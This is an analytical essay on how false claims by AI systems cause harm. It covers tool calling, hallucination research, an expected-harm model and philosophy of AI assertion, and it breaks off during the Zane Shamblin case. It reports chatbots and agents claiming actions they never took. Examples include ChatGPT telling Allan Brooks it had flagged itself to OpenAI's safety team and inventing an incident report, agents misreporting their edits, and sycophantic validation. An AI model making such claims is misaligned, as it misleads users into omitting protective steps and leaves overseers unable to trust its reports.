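# Harms from False or Unfounded Claims by AI Systems That Users Act Upon

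## What these claims are and how they lead to harm

AI systems built on language models, such as chatbots, search assistants and software agents, sometimes make false or unfounded claims, and people sometimes act on them. Suppose a user receives threats in an online game and asks a chatbot to report the sender. The chatbot replies, "I have reported it to the safety team," but it has no connection to any safety team and has not reported anything. The user, who was about to look for the reporting form, waits instead. The safety team does not act because it has received no report, and the user has no reason to suspect this.

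### How the sentence comes about

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a short word or part of a word). Software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until it picks an end marker. No step in this loop checks whether a sentence is true. The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, developers fit the model to an enormous body of text. In post-training, they adjust it to favour answers that people or automatic graders score highly.

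Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, showed why pretraining produces falsehoods even when the training text is free of errors. They proved that a model's rate of false output is, roughly, at least twice its error rate at sorting valid statements from invalid ones. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. They argue that falsehoods persist after post-training because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore scores 0.05 points on average, more than admitting ignorance. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 to give Kalai's birthday only if it was known, it gave three different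 wrong dates in three attempts.

Prose alone changes nothing outside the conversation. For that the model needs a tool call, a structured request that makes other software do something. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for programmers, divides the process into five steps, which in the reporting case would run as follows:

1. The application sends the model the user's message and a list of available tools, one of which files reports.
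2. The model returns a request to use that tool, with the sender's name filled in.
3. The application runs its own code, which files the report.
4. The application sends the outcome back to the model, perhaps with a case number.
5. The model writes the reply that the user sees.

Anthropic's *How tool use works* puts the division of labour bluntly: "The model never runs anything on its own."

A model can write "I have reported it" before it has reported anything, because the confirmation and the tool call are both strings of tokens, and it can generate the first without the second. After a request to report something, a confirmation is presumably among the likelier continuations, since such exchanges between people tend to go that way. Sometimes the product has no reporting tool, and sometimes it has one but the model writes the confirmation without waiting for it.

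*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) documents models giving final answers without waiting for tool results. The study ran thirteen models, mostly older ones, on simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. In one set of runs, 469 transcripts from the commercial models contained no executed tool call. In 462 of those, the model had written the request for an action and the final answer in a single response. The surrounding software gave priority to the final answer and closed the session before the action ran, so the answer stated whatever result the model expected. The software was partly at fault. Qwen2.5-14B issued tool calls in 61% of transcripts under this set-up and in 93.5% under its native calling format.

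A tool can also run and fail. Whether the model reports the failure honestly depends largely on whether the failure is visible to it. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents that received an explicit notice of failure reported it honestly, and most of the made-up values came in runs without such a notice.

### Types of claim

Six types of statement matter here. They differ in what someone would have to look at to find them out.

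| Type | Example | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| False fact: a wrong statement about the world | "You can take up to eight grams a day", for a drug with a limit of four | A reliable reference |
| Fabricated record: a made-up source, citation, search result or log entry | The title of a dissertation that nobody wrote | The library, database or log |
| Claimed action: a statement that the system has done something, when it has not | "I have reported it" | The transcript of tool calls |
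| Empty assurance: a statement that something will happen, with nothing in place to make it happen | "A colleague will call you tonight" | Whether any such arrangement exists |
| Invented appeal: a made-up request or summons that asks the user to act | "They will delete me on Friday. Please copy me out" | The situation that the appeal describes |
| False claim of identity or qualification | "I am a licensed pharmacist" | Who or what is writing |

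Real cases often involve more than one kind of false claim. According to eWeek, a user of the coding assistant Cursor complained in 2025 of being logged out when switching devices and received an email from "Sam", a chatbot. The email described the logouts as a deliberate security feature that limited each subscription to one device, but Cursor had no such policy. The false fact did the damage, though signing the email with a human first name may have made it more believable. A false claim to have completed an action can also appear in work that is mostly sound. *Babysitting AI Agents*, a 2026 study of users' complaints, paraphrases a user who discovered that one of 15 files had never changed, although the agent had reported changing it.

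The usual sense of hallucination best fits the claims at the top of the table. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) takes from earlier surveys the distinction between factuality hallucinations, which conflict with verifiable facts about the world, and faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from what the user put in. Anyone with a good reference work can check a drug limit, but "I have reported it" is a claim about the system's own conduct, and the evidence is in a transcript that users of consumer chatbots usually cannot see. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) makes a similar distinction for overclaims, which are reports of work that the agent's own transcript contradicts. Overclaims differ from related kinds of falsehood in what the statement is about, what one checks it against or what provokes it. Usage is not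 settled, however. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a test of agents on office software, labels claimed actions "action hallucination".

A statement can also be unfounded without being false. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that writes "the tests pass" after the program that runs the tests has crashed. The tests might well pass, but the agent had no evidence either way, and a person who ships the code because of that statement is relying on luck.

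Flattery of the user's views, which researchers call sycophancy, is a separate problem. A sycophantic answer follows the user's opinion and reverses if the opinion does. Such an answer may happen to be true, and a false claim such as "I have reported it" doesn't flatter anyone's opinion. Sycophancy and false claims may share a cause in post-training, since *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists human raters' preference for responses that agree with them among the explanations of hallucination.

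Deliberate deception requires an intention to mislead. Shao (2025) argues in *New sources of inaccuracy?* that hallucinations lack this intention, and gives the example of Google's AI Overview presenting an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. However, AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* notes experiments in which models wrote in their reasoning that they intended to lie and then did so, though it calls this rare. Whether any of these statements is a lie, or even an assertion, is disputed, but the answer doesn't change the effect on a user who acts on one, such as the user who waits for the safety team.

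### Harm by action and by omission

The harm a statement causes is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021) had this comparison in mind in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* when they warned of unethical or illegal acts that users would not otherwise have performed. Lijo (2026) applies it to office work in *Counting the Bandages*, taking the share of finished documents that contain an error when people use an AI tool and subtracting the share when they work without it. The difference can be negative, because a tool may catch more mistakes than it adds.

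If the user would have taken eight grams anyway, the false limit did no additional harm, however bad the outcome. If the safety team never reads its reports, the false confirmation did the user very little harm. The comparison also requires specifying what would have happened without the statement. In the reporting case, the natural alternative is that the chatbot honestly replies that it cannot file reports, and the user then fills in the form.

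A false claim can cause harm by action, as when a user takes the wrong dose, or by omission, as when a user gives up on the reporting form and so does not do something they would otherwise have done. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises a similar distinction in research on automation between errors of commission, in which people follow incorrect advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the aid did not flag. The match is imperfect because the person in the automation case never learns of the problem, while the user in the example knew about it and did not act because of the AI's claim.

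Omissions are probably harder to catch. A wrong dose causes symptoms, or a pharmacist may query it. When nobody has filed a report, the user hears nothing, just as they would expect to while a team looks into a complaint. The loss tends to grow in the meantime.

In both kinds of case, someone believes the statement, acts or fails to act because of it, and a loss follows, whether or not the statement is corrected along the way. The statement's wording gives little protection. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) measured hedging in models' answers and found that 75.3% of wrong answers had no hedge. Hedges were more common in wrong answers than in right ones (24.7% against 11.1%), but 40.2% of the unhedged answers on that test were still wrong. Studies cited in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) also found that people treated fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign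 of accuracy, though neither is a reliable one.

Correcting a false or unfounded claim can interrupt the process that leads to harm at any step. A correction that comes before the user acts prevents the loss. Afterwards, it may only limit the loss, and it may do nothing if the user has already missed a deadline or swallowed a pill.

### Expected harm

A simple product puts the links together:

expected harm = N × p × u × (1 − c) × L

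N is the number of statements, and p is the share of them that are false. u is the share of false statements that people act on (refraining counts as acting), and c is the share of those acted-on statements that someone catches in time. L is the average loss from each acted-on false statement that no one catches in time, minus what the user would have lost anyway. The numbers below are illustrative, with N set to one million.

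| | False statements | Acted on | Not caught in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 2%, u = 50%, c = 60% | 20,000 | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| p = 1%, u = 80%, c = 20% | 10,000 | 8,000 | 6,400 |

The system in the lower row makes half as many errors but causes 60% more harmful acts, because u × (1 − c), the chance that a user acts on a false statement and no check catches it, has risen from 0.20 to 0.64. Harm rises whenever this chance grows by a larger factor than the error rate, p, falls. But the chance cannot exceed 1, so once p drops below 0.4%, the total stays under 4,000 even if users act on every statement and nobody checks.

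That limit assumes that N stays constant, but better systems attract more use. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of an agency that reviews applications. AI-assisted development triples the number of applications and better screening halves the error rate, so harmful approvals rise by half.

People may check an AI system's output less as the system improves. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) studies this problem for paid reviewers, using a model in which the final output is wrong only if the AI errs and the reviewer misses the error. When pay depends only on measured accuracy, the payment needed to sustain a given level of effort grows without bound as the AI's error rate, p, approaches zero. Under the simplest pay schemes, it grows at least in proportion to 1/p. The paper proposes planting errors and paying reviewers a bonus for finding them.

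Lijo reaches a milder conclusion for people who judge the error rate correctly and bear all the consequences of a missed error. As the AI improves, they reduce their checking just enough that the rate of missed errors stays constant, until the AI is so good that checking is no longer worth the time. If finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten and cleaning up after a missed one takes 600, that rate is 5 / (600 − 10), or about 0.85%, whether the AI errs in 2% of drafts or in 20%. A better AI then saves time but doesn't reduce missed errors. Under Lijo's assumptions, the total number of missed errors rises only if people overrate the AI. Someone who thinks it is ten times more reliable than it is, but still does some checking, misses ten times as many errors.

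In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 résumés each with AI recommendations of varying quality, and told them how good their AI was. According to HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, recruiters whose AI was right about 75% of the time outperformed those whose AI was right about 85% of the time. The recruiters with the less accurate AI spent longer on each application and were less likely to take the recommended candidate. These were predictions about job candidates, which are very different from a chatbot's reports of its own actions, and the recruiters had the résumés to check them against. Still, the result shows that the pattern in the lower row of the table can occur in practice.

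The formula multiplies averages, so it understates the loss when the more expensive errors are also the ones people seldom catch. For example, if half of the 10,000 false statements acted on in the upper row cost $10 each and half cost $190, the average is $100. If people catch 60% of each kind, the loss is $400,000. If they catch 90% of the $10 errors and 30% of the $190 errors, they still catch 60% overall, but the loss is $670,000. An AI system's false claim to have called for help would be among the expensive errors if nobody noticed until it was too late.

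## Whether it matters that the statement is a lie, an assertion or neither

That formula does not include what the AI system believed or meant. Beliefs and intentions matter a great deal between people. If a human moderator writes "I have reported it" without having done so, that is a lie, and the moderator owes the user an explanation. When a chatbot produces the same words, philosophers disagree about whether anyone has said anything.

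The dispute is mostly about whether AI systems can assert, meaning put something forward as true. A lie is usually defined as a false assertion that the speaker does not believe, so a system that cannot assert cannot lie. Whether a false statement counts as a lie or an assertion matters little for the size of the loss, but it matters more for how such statements arise, who is accountable for them and how to prevent them.

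### Theories of what a chatbot's output is

*Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) gives three reasons to take seriously the idea that chatbots make assertions. First, chatbots are arguably meant, in part, to be informative, and people keep using them because they often are. Second, chatbots switch between what look like different kinds of speech, such as asking, warning, quoting and storytelling, and anyone who complains that they hallucinate assumes that some of this output presents things as fact. Third, when challenged on a statement, a chatbot will often defend, explain or withdraw it, much as a person would. The doubts concern whether a chatbot understands its words, has beliefs and intentions, can keep track of what its listener knows, and is subject to the norms that govern assertion.

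*AI assertion* (Butlin and Viebahn, 2025) gives a norm-based argument that an entity can assert only if its outputs have the function of describing the world and the agents it deals with can sanction it. A model that has only been pretrained fails the first requirement. Fine-tuning for correctness may allow a model to meet it, but the model still cannot be sanctioned. Williams and Bayne explain that sanction requires listeners to keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker to be sensitive to this, and the loss of credibility to be bad for the speaker. Users do learn how far to trust a chatbot, and human ratings shape its behaviour in post-training, but losing credibility cannot be bad for a system without interests. Butlin and Viebahn compare such a system to a thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings, which recalibrates itself after enough complaints but hardly seems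 to assert the temperature.

Williams and Bayne reply that a system that meets two of the three conditions for sanctions has part of what assertion takes, and they call its output proto-assertion. They compare it to a toddler who, asked about the day, answers "zoo!" The toddler may have a shaky grasp of the word and little sense of what the listener knows, but is clearly on the way to asserting. The main objection, from Green and Michel (2022), is that asserting and promising do not come in degrees. In practice, adults also discount what a toddler says because it sounds like a toddler, whereas a chatbot with a partial grasp of its words sounds like a fluent adult.

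In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) argues that the output of current chatbots is literally meaningless, because they have no communicative intentions and do not follow linguistic conventions. People treat it as meaningful as a kind of make-believe, with the text as a prop. A prop need not be made for the purpose, so an actor can use a banana as the dagger that stabs Caesar. Make-believe can also teach people about the real world, as when someone learns where Crotone is by imagining Italy as a boot. Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on the early chatbot ELIZA for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum thought such users were deluded, but Mallory thinks she was engaging in make-believe.

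Williams and Bayne object that, on this view, a chatbot differs from a calculator only in being a better prop. The user who waits for the safety team raises another difficulty, because that user is not pretending that a report exists. Mallory accepts that some people are deluded about chatbots. But even a user who knows that the conversation is a sort of game has to accept some of its claims as true outside the game to learn anything from them, and can accept false claims in the same way.

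On proxy views, a person or company speaks through the machine. Nickel (2013), discussed by Williams and Bayne, imagines a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. She says the words, but the request is his. Green and Michel's example is a police department whose AI system issues traffic fines that the department stands behind. The proxy view fits a customer-service bot quite well. It fits a general-purpose chatbot less well, because nobody at the company has seen or endorsed the particular sentence. Williams and Bayne also use a dilemma from Butlin and Viebahn. If a proxy simply reads out someone's script, chatbots seem to do more than that. If a proxy has some freedom in what to say on the other's behalf, it needs certain mental capacities, but chatbots were called proxies because they lack those capacities.

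Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) call the output of language models bullshit, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined as speech produced without concern for whether it is true. Their abstract, reprinted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, describes the models as "in an important way indifferent to the truth of their outputs". They distinguish hard bullshit, which involves an intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is up to, from soft bullshit, which involves no such intention. A system without a mind could therefore produce only the soft kind.

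Fisher (2024) replies that even soft bullshit requires a speaker who says something. Wind that whistles "shhh" through the trees says nothing, so it cannot be indifferent to the truth of what it says. Fisher therefore proposes the term "mindless bullshitting" for issuing propositional content in response to a fact-seeking prompt without having assessed whether it is true. In October 2023, Fisher asked ChatGPT about the time John Major, the former British prime minister, fell in a pond. The reply was a false account of a garden party in the summer of 1992, with photographers present. In November, the same prompt produced a reply that there was no record of such an incident, although other users could still get false accounts from similar prompts.

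By Fisher's definition, a system is no longer bullshitting once it makes some attempt at verification, even against poor sources. A chatbot that takes its eight-gram limit from an unreliable website is therefore not bullshitting, but the patient still takes eight grams. Looking things up online also would not help with "I have reported it", because that claim is about the system's own conduct.

In *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, Freiman (2024) starts from the hearer. Philosophers usually expect someone who gives testimony to intend it, to be responsible for its truth and to be the kind of entity one can trust. Freiman assigns responsibility and trust to the people and institutions behind the machine, and sets three conditions for AI testimony. The output must state or imply a proposition, an AI must generate it with no other human directly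 involved, and receiving it must feel like receiving it from a person. Because Freiman is defining a way of gaining knowledge, the full definition also requires the proposition to be true, which excludes a false confirmation even though it reaches the user in the same way as a true one.

*Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (Almotahari, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that a similar feeling is enough. When people pass on knowledge in the standard way, the speaker considers the listener's aims and tries to get things right for them. Almotahari calls this discursive respect and argues that present language models are incapable of it. If so, people may learn from a chatbot roughly as they learn from a reliable clock, without anyone vouching for what they learn.

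The theories disagree about what has happened when a chatbot confirms a report that does not exist.

| Theory | What "I have reported it" is | Who has spoken |
|---|---|---|
| Butlin and Viebahn | Descriptive output at most | Nobody, unless a person is using the system as a proxy |
| Williams and Bayne | A proto-assertion | The chatbot, in a partial sense |
| Mallory | Meaningless text, treated as an assertion in make-believe | A fictional character |
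| Nickel; Green and Michel | An assertion by proxy | The company, if it stands behind the output |
| Fisher | Mindless bullshit, if a request to report someone counts as fact-seeking | Possibly nobody |
| Freiman | Like AI testimony, but false | An AI system, with people answerable for it |

In every row, the user waits and the safety team has no report.

### The argument that harm does not depend on formal status

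The argument has two premises:

1. A false statement causes harm through what the hearer comes to believe and do.
2. What the hearer believes and does depends on the wording, the setting and the source's past reliability, and not on the speaker's inner state.

If a false statement does harm when people act on it, and they decide whether to act from its wording, its setting and the speaker's track record, then a lie does the same harm as a false statement from a machine that cannot lie, provided all three are the same. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) reaches this conclusion about AI systems, arguing that the harms of lying "do not hinge on" whether a system could be said to believe its false claims.

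Freiman and Miller, in a passage that Almotahari quotes, ask why an airport announcement should be an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer makes the same one on the same loudspeaker. If the announcement gives the wrong gate, passengers miss their flight either way. Almotahari, who rejects AI assertion, acknowledges that the speaker's attitudes may have no bearing on how listeners get knowledge from the words. Perhaps all that matters is whether a reliable process produced them.

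An actor who shouts "fire" in a play asserts nothing, and the audience stays seated because they know it is part of the play. A passer-by who hears the shout through an open door may call the fire brigade. If a real fire starts backstage and the actor shouts "fire" in earnest, the audience may well stay seated again and people could die, although the assertion is sincere and true. In each case, people's response depends on what they take the shout to be.

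It is safer to say that harm comes through how the recipient responds than through what the recipient believes. People act on statements that they do not fully believe, as when someone thinks there is a one in ten chance that a chatbot's plea for rescue is real and decides to help just in case. Software acts without believing anything. For example, a deployment program that reads "the tests pass" will release the code.

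Some philosophers would add that a lie wrongs the person who hears it, whatever its consequences. Freiman cites Annette Baier's view that someone we trust can betray us, whereas something we merely rely on can only disappoint us. Feeling betrayed is a harm, and it can outlast the practical loss. But whether people feel betrayed depends on what they believe. A user who mistakes a chatbot for a friend can feel betrayed by it, while a person who never discovers a friend's lie doesn't feel betrayed. A lie that affects nobody's life may still be a wrong, but the formula doesn't measure wrongs of that kind.

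*LLM-generated text is not testimony* poses a more serious challenge to the premise about wording, setting and reliability. It argues that text "does not screen off thought", meaning that how a reader should respond to a text depends on the process that produced it, even when two processes produce identical words. It also points out that people who assert something in public are expected to stake some of their reputation on it. Considering the process is good advice, but readers can follow it only as far as they know or guess what the process was. In the reporting case, the user sees a confirmation inside an official product and reasonably assumes that some process stands behind it. That assumption leads the user to wait, whether or not it is true.

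So the premise has to count the hearer's beliefs about the speaker as part of the setting. Telling people that a statement comes from a machine, or from a character in a story, might reduce harm because it may change what they think they are hearing. Whether the statement is actually a lie, an assertion or neither doesn't have this effect if nobody notices.

### How a speaker's state can still affect the loss

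The comparison so far has been between single statements with identical wording. But an AI system makes millions of statements, and the process that produces them affects which falsehoods appear, who receives them and what they are about.

Evans and colleagues define an AI lie as a false statement "strategically selected and optimised for the speaker's benefit", with little or no optimisation for truth. The definition does not require the speaker to have beliefs or intentions. They suggest testing a statement by imagining similar situations in which the facts, or what would benefit the speaker, are different. They count a false statement as a lie if it changes with the benefit and hardly at all with the facts.

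Random errors are often implausible or unimportant. Evans and colleagues thought the false statements of GPT-3, a model from 2020, did little harm partly for this reason and partly because it was wrong so often that people knew not to trust it. Selected falsehoods are more dangerous because selection can favour the ones people believe. A system could tell experts the truth and mislead only the people who know least about a topic, so that nobody who could expose the falsehood would see it.

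Two systems can have the same error rate but very different values of u and c in the formula. Suppose each makes 1,000 false statements. If the errors are random, people might act on 300 and catch 60% of those in time, which leaves 120. If training has favoured convincing falsehoods, people might act on 800 and catch 10% of those in time, which leaves 720. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how such training could multiply harm sixfold without increasing the number of errors.

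This kind of selection can happen without anyone planning it. Raters who cannot see the tool calls may well prefer "I have reported it" to "I have no way to report this", and training on their ratings would then favour the false confirmation because it pleases people. It is unclear whether this is enough optimisation to make the confirmation a lie on this definition, but the training would still make such falsehoods more common in the situations where users most want to hear them.

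A speaker's sincerity also affects what happens after the statement. A moderator who sincerely believes that the report went out, and later finds it among the drafts, will probably send it and apologise for the delay. A moderator who lied has a reason to keep quiet. Sincerity in a person therefore tends to raise c, the chance that someone catches the error in time. A typical chatbot neither corrects the error nor hides it, because it generates nothing more until the user writes again. Having a reputation to lose probably lowers p, since people who expect mistakes to hurt them check before they speak. The capacities that Butlin and Viebahn require for assertion are thus useful to the listener, even though the listener can't see them. A product can provide some of the same protection, for example with software that compares each confirmation with the record of tool calls and alerts the user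 to a mismatch.

If the words, the hearer's beliefs about their source and the later corrections are the same, it still makes no difference to the loss whether the statement was a lie, an assertion or neither. But those things depend on the kind of system that produced the statement.

### Role play that the user takes seriously

A chatbot playing a flirtatious character might tell a user, "Come and see me," and give a real street address. The character is fictional, and on most theories nobody has asserted that it lives there, but the user can still travel to the address. In 2025 a man died after setting out to meet a Facebook Messenger persona that had given him an address.

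Mallory's theory helps explain why addresses are risky in role play. Fiction often uses real places as props. The fictional Sherlock Holmes lived near Regent's Park because Baker Street, a real street, is near it. Readers who know they are reading a story don't expect to find him there. A chat has no cover or stage to mark where the story stops, and the same chatbot may give recipes and train times a minute later.

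Developers' written rules generally exempt role play from honesty requirements. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave, applies its honesty norms to sincere assertions. Role play that the user has set up does not count as lying under those norms, though Claude must not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, a similar document, state that role play does not violate their honesty norms, even when the assistant denies being an AI.

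The exemption for role play is clearly right when a novelist asks for a villain's monologue. The villain's claims are false, but the novelist knows it, and a ban would make the tool useless for fiction. The exemption is justified because the user and the system's designers both understand the words as pretence. That justification no longer holds when the user takes the words as sincere. This can happen because a company rather than the user set up the persona, because the user is confused or very young, or because a long conversation has drifted from a story into what the user treats as a relationship. In such cases the exemption may correctly classify the output as role play but leave the user unprotected.

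Fisher's account suggests a better boundary. Fisher argues that whether a chatbot's output can be true or false depends on what the user is asking for. A fact-seeking prompt calls for reliable information, while a request for fiction does not. "Is that really where you live?" may be a line in the game or a sincere question, and a system that cannot tell which should treat it as sincere, because briefly interrupting a story does little harm compared with a wasted or dangerous journey. Some users never ask, so certain content deserves care even inside a story, particularly addresses, phone numbers, doses and statements that help is on its way, which people can act on in real life.

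A rule of this kind would interrupt some writers' scenes, and a system that breaks character too readily is irritating. The rule also relies on the model to detect when a user has stopped pretending, which is hard to judge from text alone.

### Apologies and promises

*Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) examines a type of statement that is not straightforwardly true or false. In one example, a user opened a conversation with Microsoft Copilot by saying that an earlier wrong answer had cost them $130. Before the user had said what the topic was, Copilot replied that it was really sorry, that the user's trust was important to it and that it could make sure to give correct information this time.

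Magnus and colleagues compare chatbot apologies with an ideal of the most serious kind of apology, which the philosopher Nick Smith describes with twelve features. These include accepting responsibility for the wrong, having the standing to accept it, regretting it unconditionally and committing to reform. A recorded message that apologises for the wait on a bank's phone line has almost none of them. They argue that even an elaborate chatbot apology is in the same category as the recording, because a chatbot has no first-person beliefs about what it did and is not a moral agent that can take responsibility. Treating the apology as make-believe doesn't solve the problem, because pretending that a chatbot is sorry mostly leads to more pretence about the chatbot, whereas pretending that it asserts things can direct a user to facts about the world.

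The apology is dangerous in practice because it restores trust. A user who has caught one error may reasonably check the next answer more carefully. If a warm apology convinces them that the chatbot has learned from the error, they may stop checking, which raises u and lowers c for the next false statement. But the apology is poor evidence of improvement. Magnus and colleagues note that chatbots often apologise just because a user complains, even when the complaint is unfounded.

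They accept that future systems could apologise better without feeling remorse. If a chatbot apologised more strongly for worse errors and did not apologise when it had made none, users could learn something from its apologies and act on it. An apology's value to the user would then depend on how well it tracked real errors and later behaviour. This fits the general argument that the pattern in the output matters more than the state behind it.

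Promises are similar, but the user may lose more by relying on them. In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr imagines a future version of the Alexa assistant that promises to buy a new product as soon as it becomes available but then doesn't. A promise normally creates an obligation to a particular person, who can demand that the speaker keep it. It is hard to see how Alexa could have such an obligation. But whether or not the words were a real promise, the user has stopped watching for the product and may miss it.

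People rely on one another's promises because the person who made the promise will usually remember it and has reasons to keep it. An AI assistant that says "I'll buy it for you" needs some substitute, such as a stored task and a scheduled program that places the order. The user can then count on the purchase even if philosophers are right that a machine cannot promise. Without such a substitute, the assurance is empty, and a chatbot that loses the conversation when the window closes keeps no record of having given it.

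### What formal status does decide

If Löhr's user wants compensation, Löhr argues, there may be nobody to hold responsible. He calls this a speech act responsibility gap. In another of his examples, a user tells Alexa to turn on the oven at six and comes home to cold food. Amazon replies that the device is not defective, because it is still learning. The engineers could not control or predict this mistake, and Alexa does not seem able to owe anyone anything. Löhr concludes that we must either broaden the concept of responsibility to include some chatbots, which he prefers, or accept that they do not really speak.

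The responsibility gap looks smaller for the claims that matter here. Löhr's argument depends on a product that the company openly sells as one that will make mistakes while it adapts. A company that runs a chatbot without a reporting tool knows that the tool is missing, and it can foresee that users will ask for reports and that the chatbot may claim to have made them. A responsibility gap comes from a lack of control and foresight, and the company has a good deal of both. Holding the chatbot responsible also wouldn't help the user much, since a chatbot has no money to pay for the missed purchase or the spoiled dinner. Löhr also describes the harm that chatbots can do through speech as relatively mild, which is hard to reconcile with the harm a wrong dose can do.

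Responsibility may still be spread across several parties. Freiman discusses the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it is unclear whom to blame. Evans and colleagues propose a rough division in which developers answer for systems that do not robustly aim at truth, those who instruct a system answer for falsehoods that their instructions cause, and no penalty is appropriate where misleading outside sources were to blame. Proxy theories, on which a company speaks through its chatbot, matter more for responsibility than for the size of the harm, because they prevent the company from treating the output as somebody else's words. A court in Munich has already had to decide whose statement an AI summary is.

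A statement's formal status also affects whether it was reasonable to rely on it. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey, whose account Freiman discusses, allows a communication to count as testimony if someone reasonably takes it as conveying information, though she limits testimony to persons. It is reasonable to believe a confirmation from a company's complaints bot, but much less reasonable to believe the same sentence from a pirate in an adventure game. Unreasonable reliance can cause just as large a loss, but it may change who should bear that loss.

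The choice of remedy also depends on whether the statement is a lie, an assertion or neither, and especially on the difference between honesty and truthfulness. Evans and colleagues call a system honest if it states only what it believes, and truthful if it avoids stating falsehoods. They warn against a rule that enforces only honesty, because it would require a way to determine what a system believes and could reward training that leads a system to believe convenient falsehoods. Such a system would pass every honesty check while misleading its users.

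"Truthful AI" proposes a standard against negligent falsehoods rather than lies. Negligent falsehoods are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when an AI system could feasibly have recognised this. The standard suits a model's claims about its own actions unusually well. If the model has no reporting tool, or has made no tool call, the evidence against "I have reported it" is already in its context. Someone judging the claim need not settle whether the model believed it or whether it was an assertion. If a tool failed without reporting an error, the fault more likely lies with whoever built the software that hid the failure.

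Random falsehoods and those selected by training need different repairs. Better sources and an automatic check may remove many random errors. If training has rewarded false confirmations, the same check will catch some of them, but further training may favour the ones it misses, so developers also have to change what they reward.

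## Cases in which a chatbot said that help had been called

In 2025, ChatGPT told three users in serious distress that other people would step in. It told Allan Brooks that it had reported its own behaviour to its maker, OpenAI, and told Zane Shamblin that a human was taking over the chat. Lawyers for Joshua Enneking's mother say it told him that describing an imminent suicide plan in detail would bring the police. Brooks recovered, but Shamblin and Enneking died by suicide.

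The evidence is much better for Brooks than for Enneking. An outside researcher read all of Brooks's conversations, and OpenAI answered a question about the central point. The evidence for Shamblin is a legal complaint with the log of his last conversation attached, and the evidence for Enneking is a summary by the lawyers who are suing. All three cases were among seven lawsuits filed against OpenAI in California in November 2025. The plaintiffs allege that the company released GPT-4o, the model they used, too early and despite internal warnings (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI called the situations heartbreaking and said it was reviewing the filings.

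### Allan Brooks: reports that nobody received

In May 2025, Brooks, who founded a recruiting business in Ontario, asked ChatGPT to explain pi. Over about three weeks, he spent more than 300 hours on a mathematical theory that the chatbot called revolutionary and capable of breaking the encryption behind global payments. According to the *Amended Complaint* that Social Media Victims Law Center filed on his behalf, the chatbot reassured him more than 50 times when he asked for a reality check. With the chatbot's help, he wrote to warn the US National Security Agency and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. He began to doubt the theory after describing it to another chatbot, Google's Gemini, which put the chance that the discoveries were real at close to zero.

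Brooks later confronted ChatGPT, which eventually admitted that it had reinforced a false story. He asked it to alert OpenAI's safety team, and it falsely claimed to be doing so. It replied that it was "going to escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI". In another conversation it wrote that his distressed language had automatically set off a moderation flag and that it had also triggered one manually. When he told it to prove that it was reporting itself, it answered that "multiple critical flags have been submitted from within this session". It then produced something like an incident report, in which it listed psychological harm and false technical validation among the problems, rated the incident high severity and promised that staff would review the session.

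Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, published an analysis of the conversations in October 2025. Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation shows how quickly*, reports that Adler had worked at the company for four years and knew that the chatbot had no such function, yet found its claims so convincing that he asked OpenAI whether it had added one. OpenAI confirmed that it had not, so no report existed. In Nolan's paraphrase, the company also confirmed that the bot was lying to the user.

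OpenAI could have detected the problem without any report. In one conversation, OpenAI's software for classifying chats flagged 83% of the chatbot's more than 200 messages to Brooks as excessive validation. Adler told Nolan that this signal was not connected to the rest of the company's safety process.

Brooks also emailed OpenAI's support team himself. After several automated replies, he reached a person, who wrote that his experience "goes beyond typical hallucinations or errors" and showed a critical failure of safeguards. According to Adler, most of the team's responses were generic, with advice on personalisation settings, and nobody passed the case to the Trust & Safety team.

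ChatGPT's false claims that it had reported itself seem to have done fairly little harm. Brooks's work, reputation and family relationships had already suffered by the time he asked it to file a report. An honest chatbot would have told him that it couldn't and sent him to the support desk, which he found anyway and which did little for him. The false claims may have delayed him, and they were another blow to someone who told reporters that he felt deeply betrayed.

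An OpenAI spokesperson told Nolan that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT. The spokesperson said the company had since improved its responses to people in distress by directing them to professional help and encouraging breaks in long sessions. The statement Nolan quotes does not mention the invented reports.

### Zane Shamblin: a human who never took over

Shamblin was 23 and had finished a master's degree at Texas A&M University in May 2025. By June he was telling ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts and had stopped answering his parents' calls. The *Amended Complaint* that the Social Media Victims Law Center filed for his parents alleges that the chatbot encouraged him to withdraw from his family and, on the night he died, encouraged his suicide.

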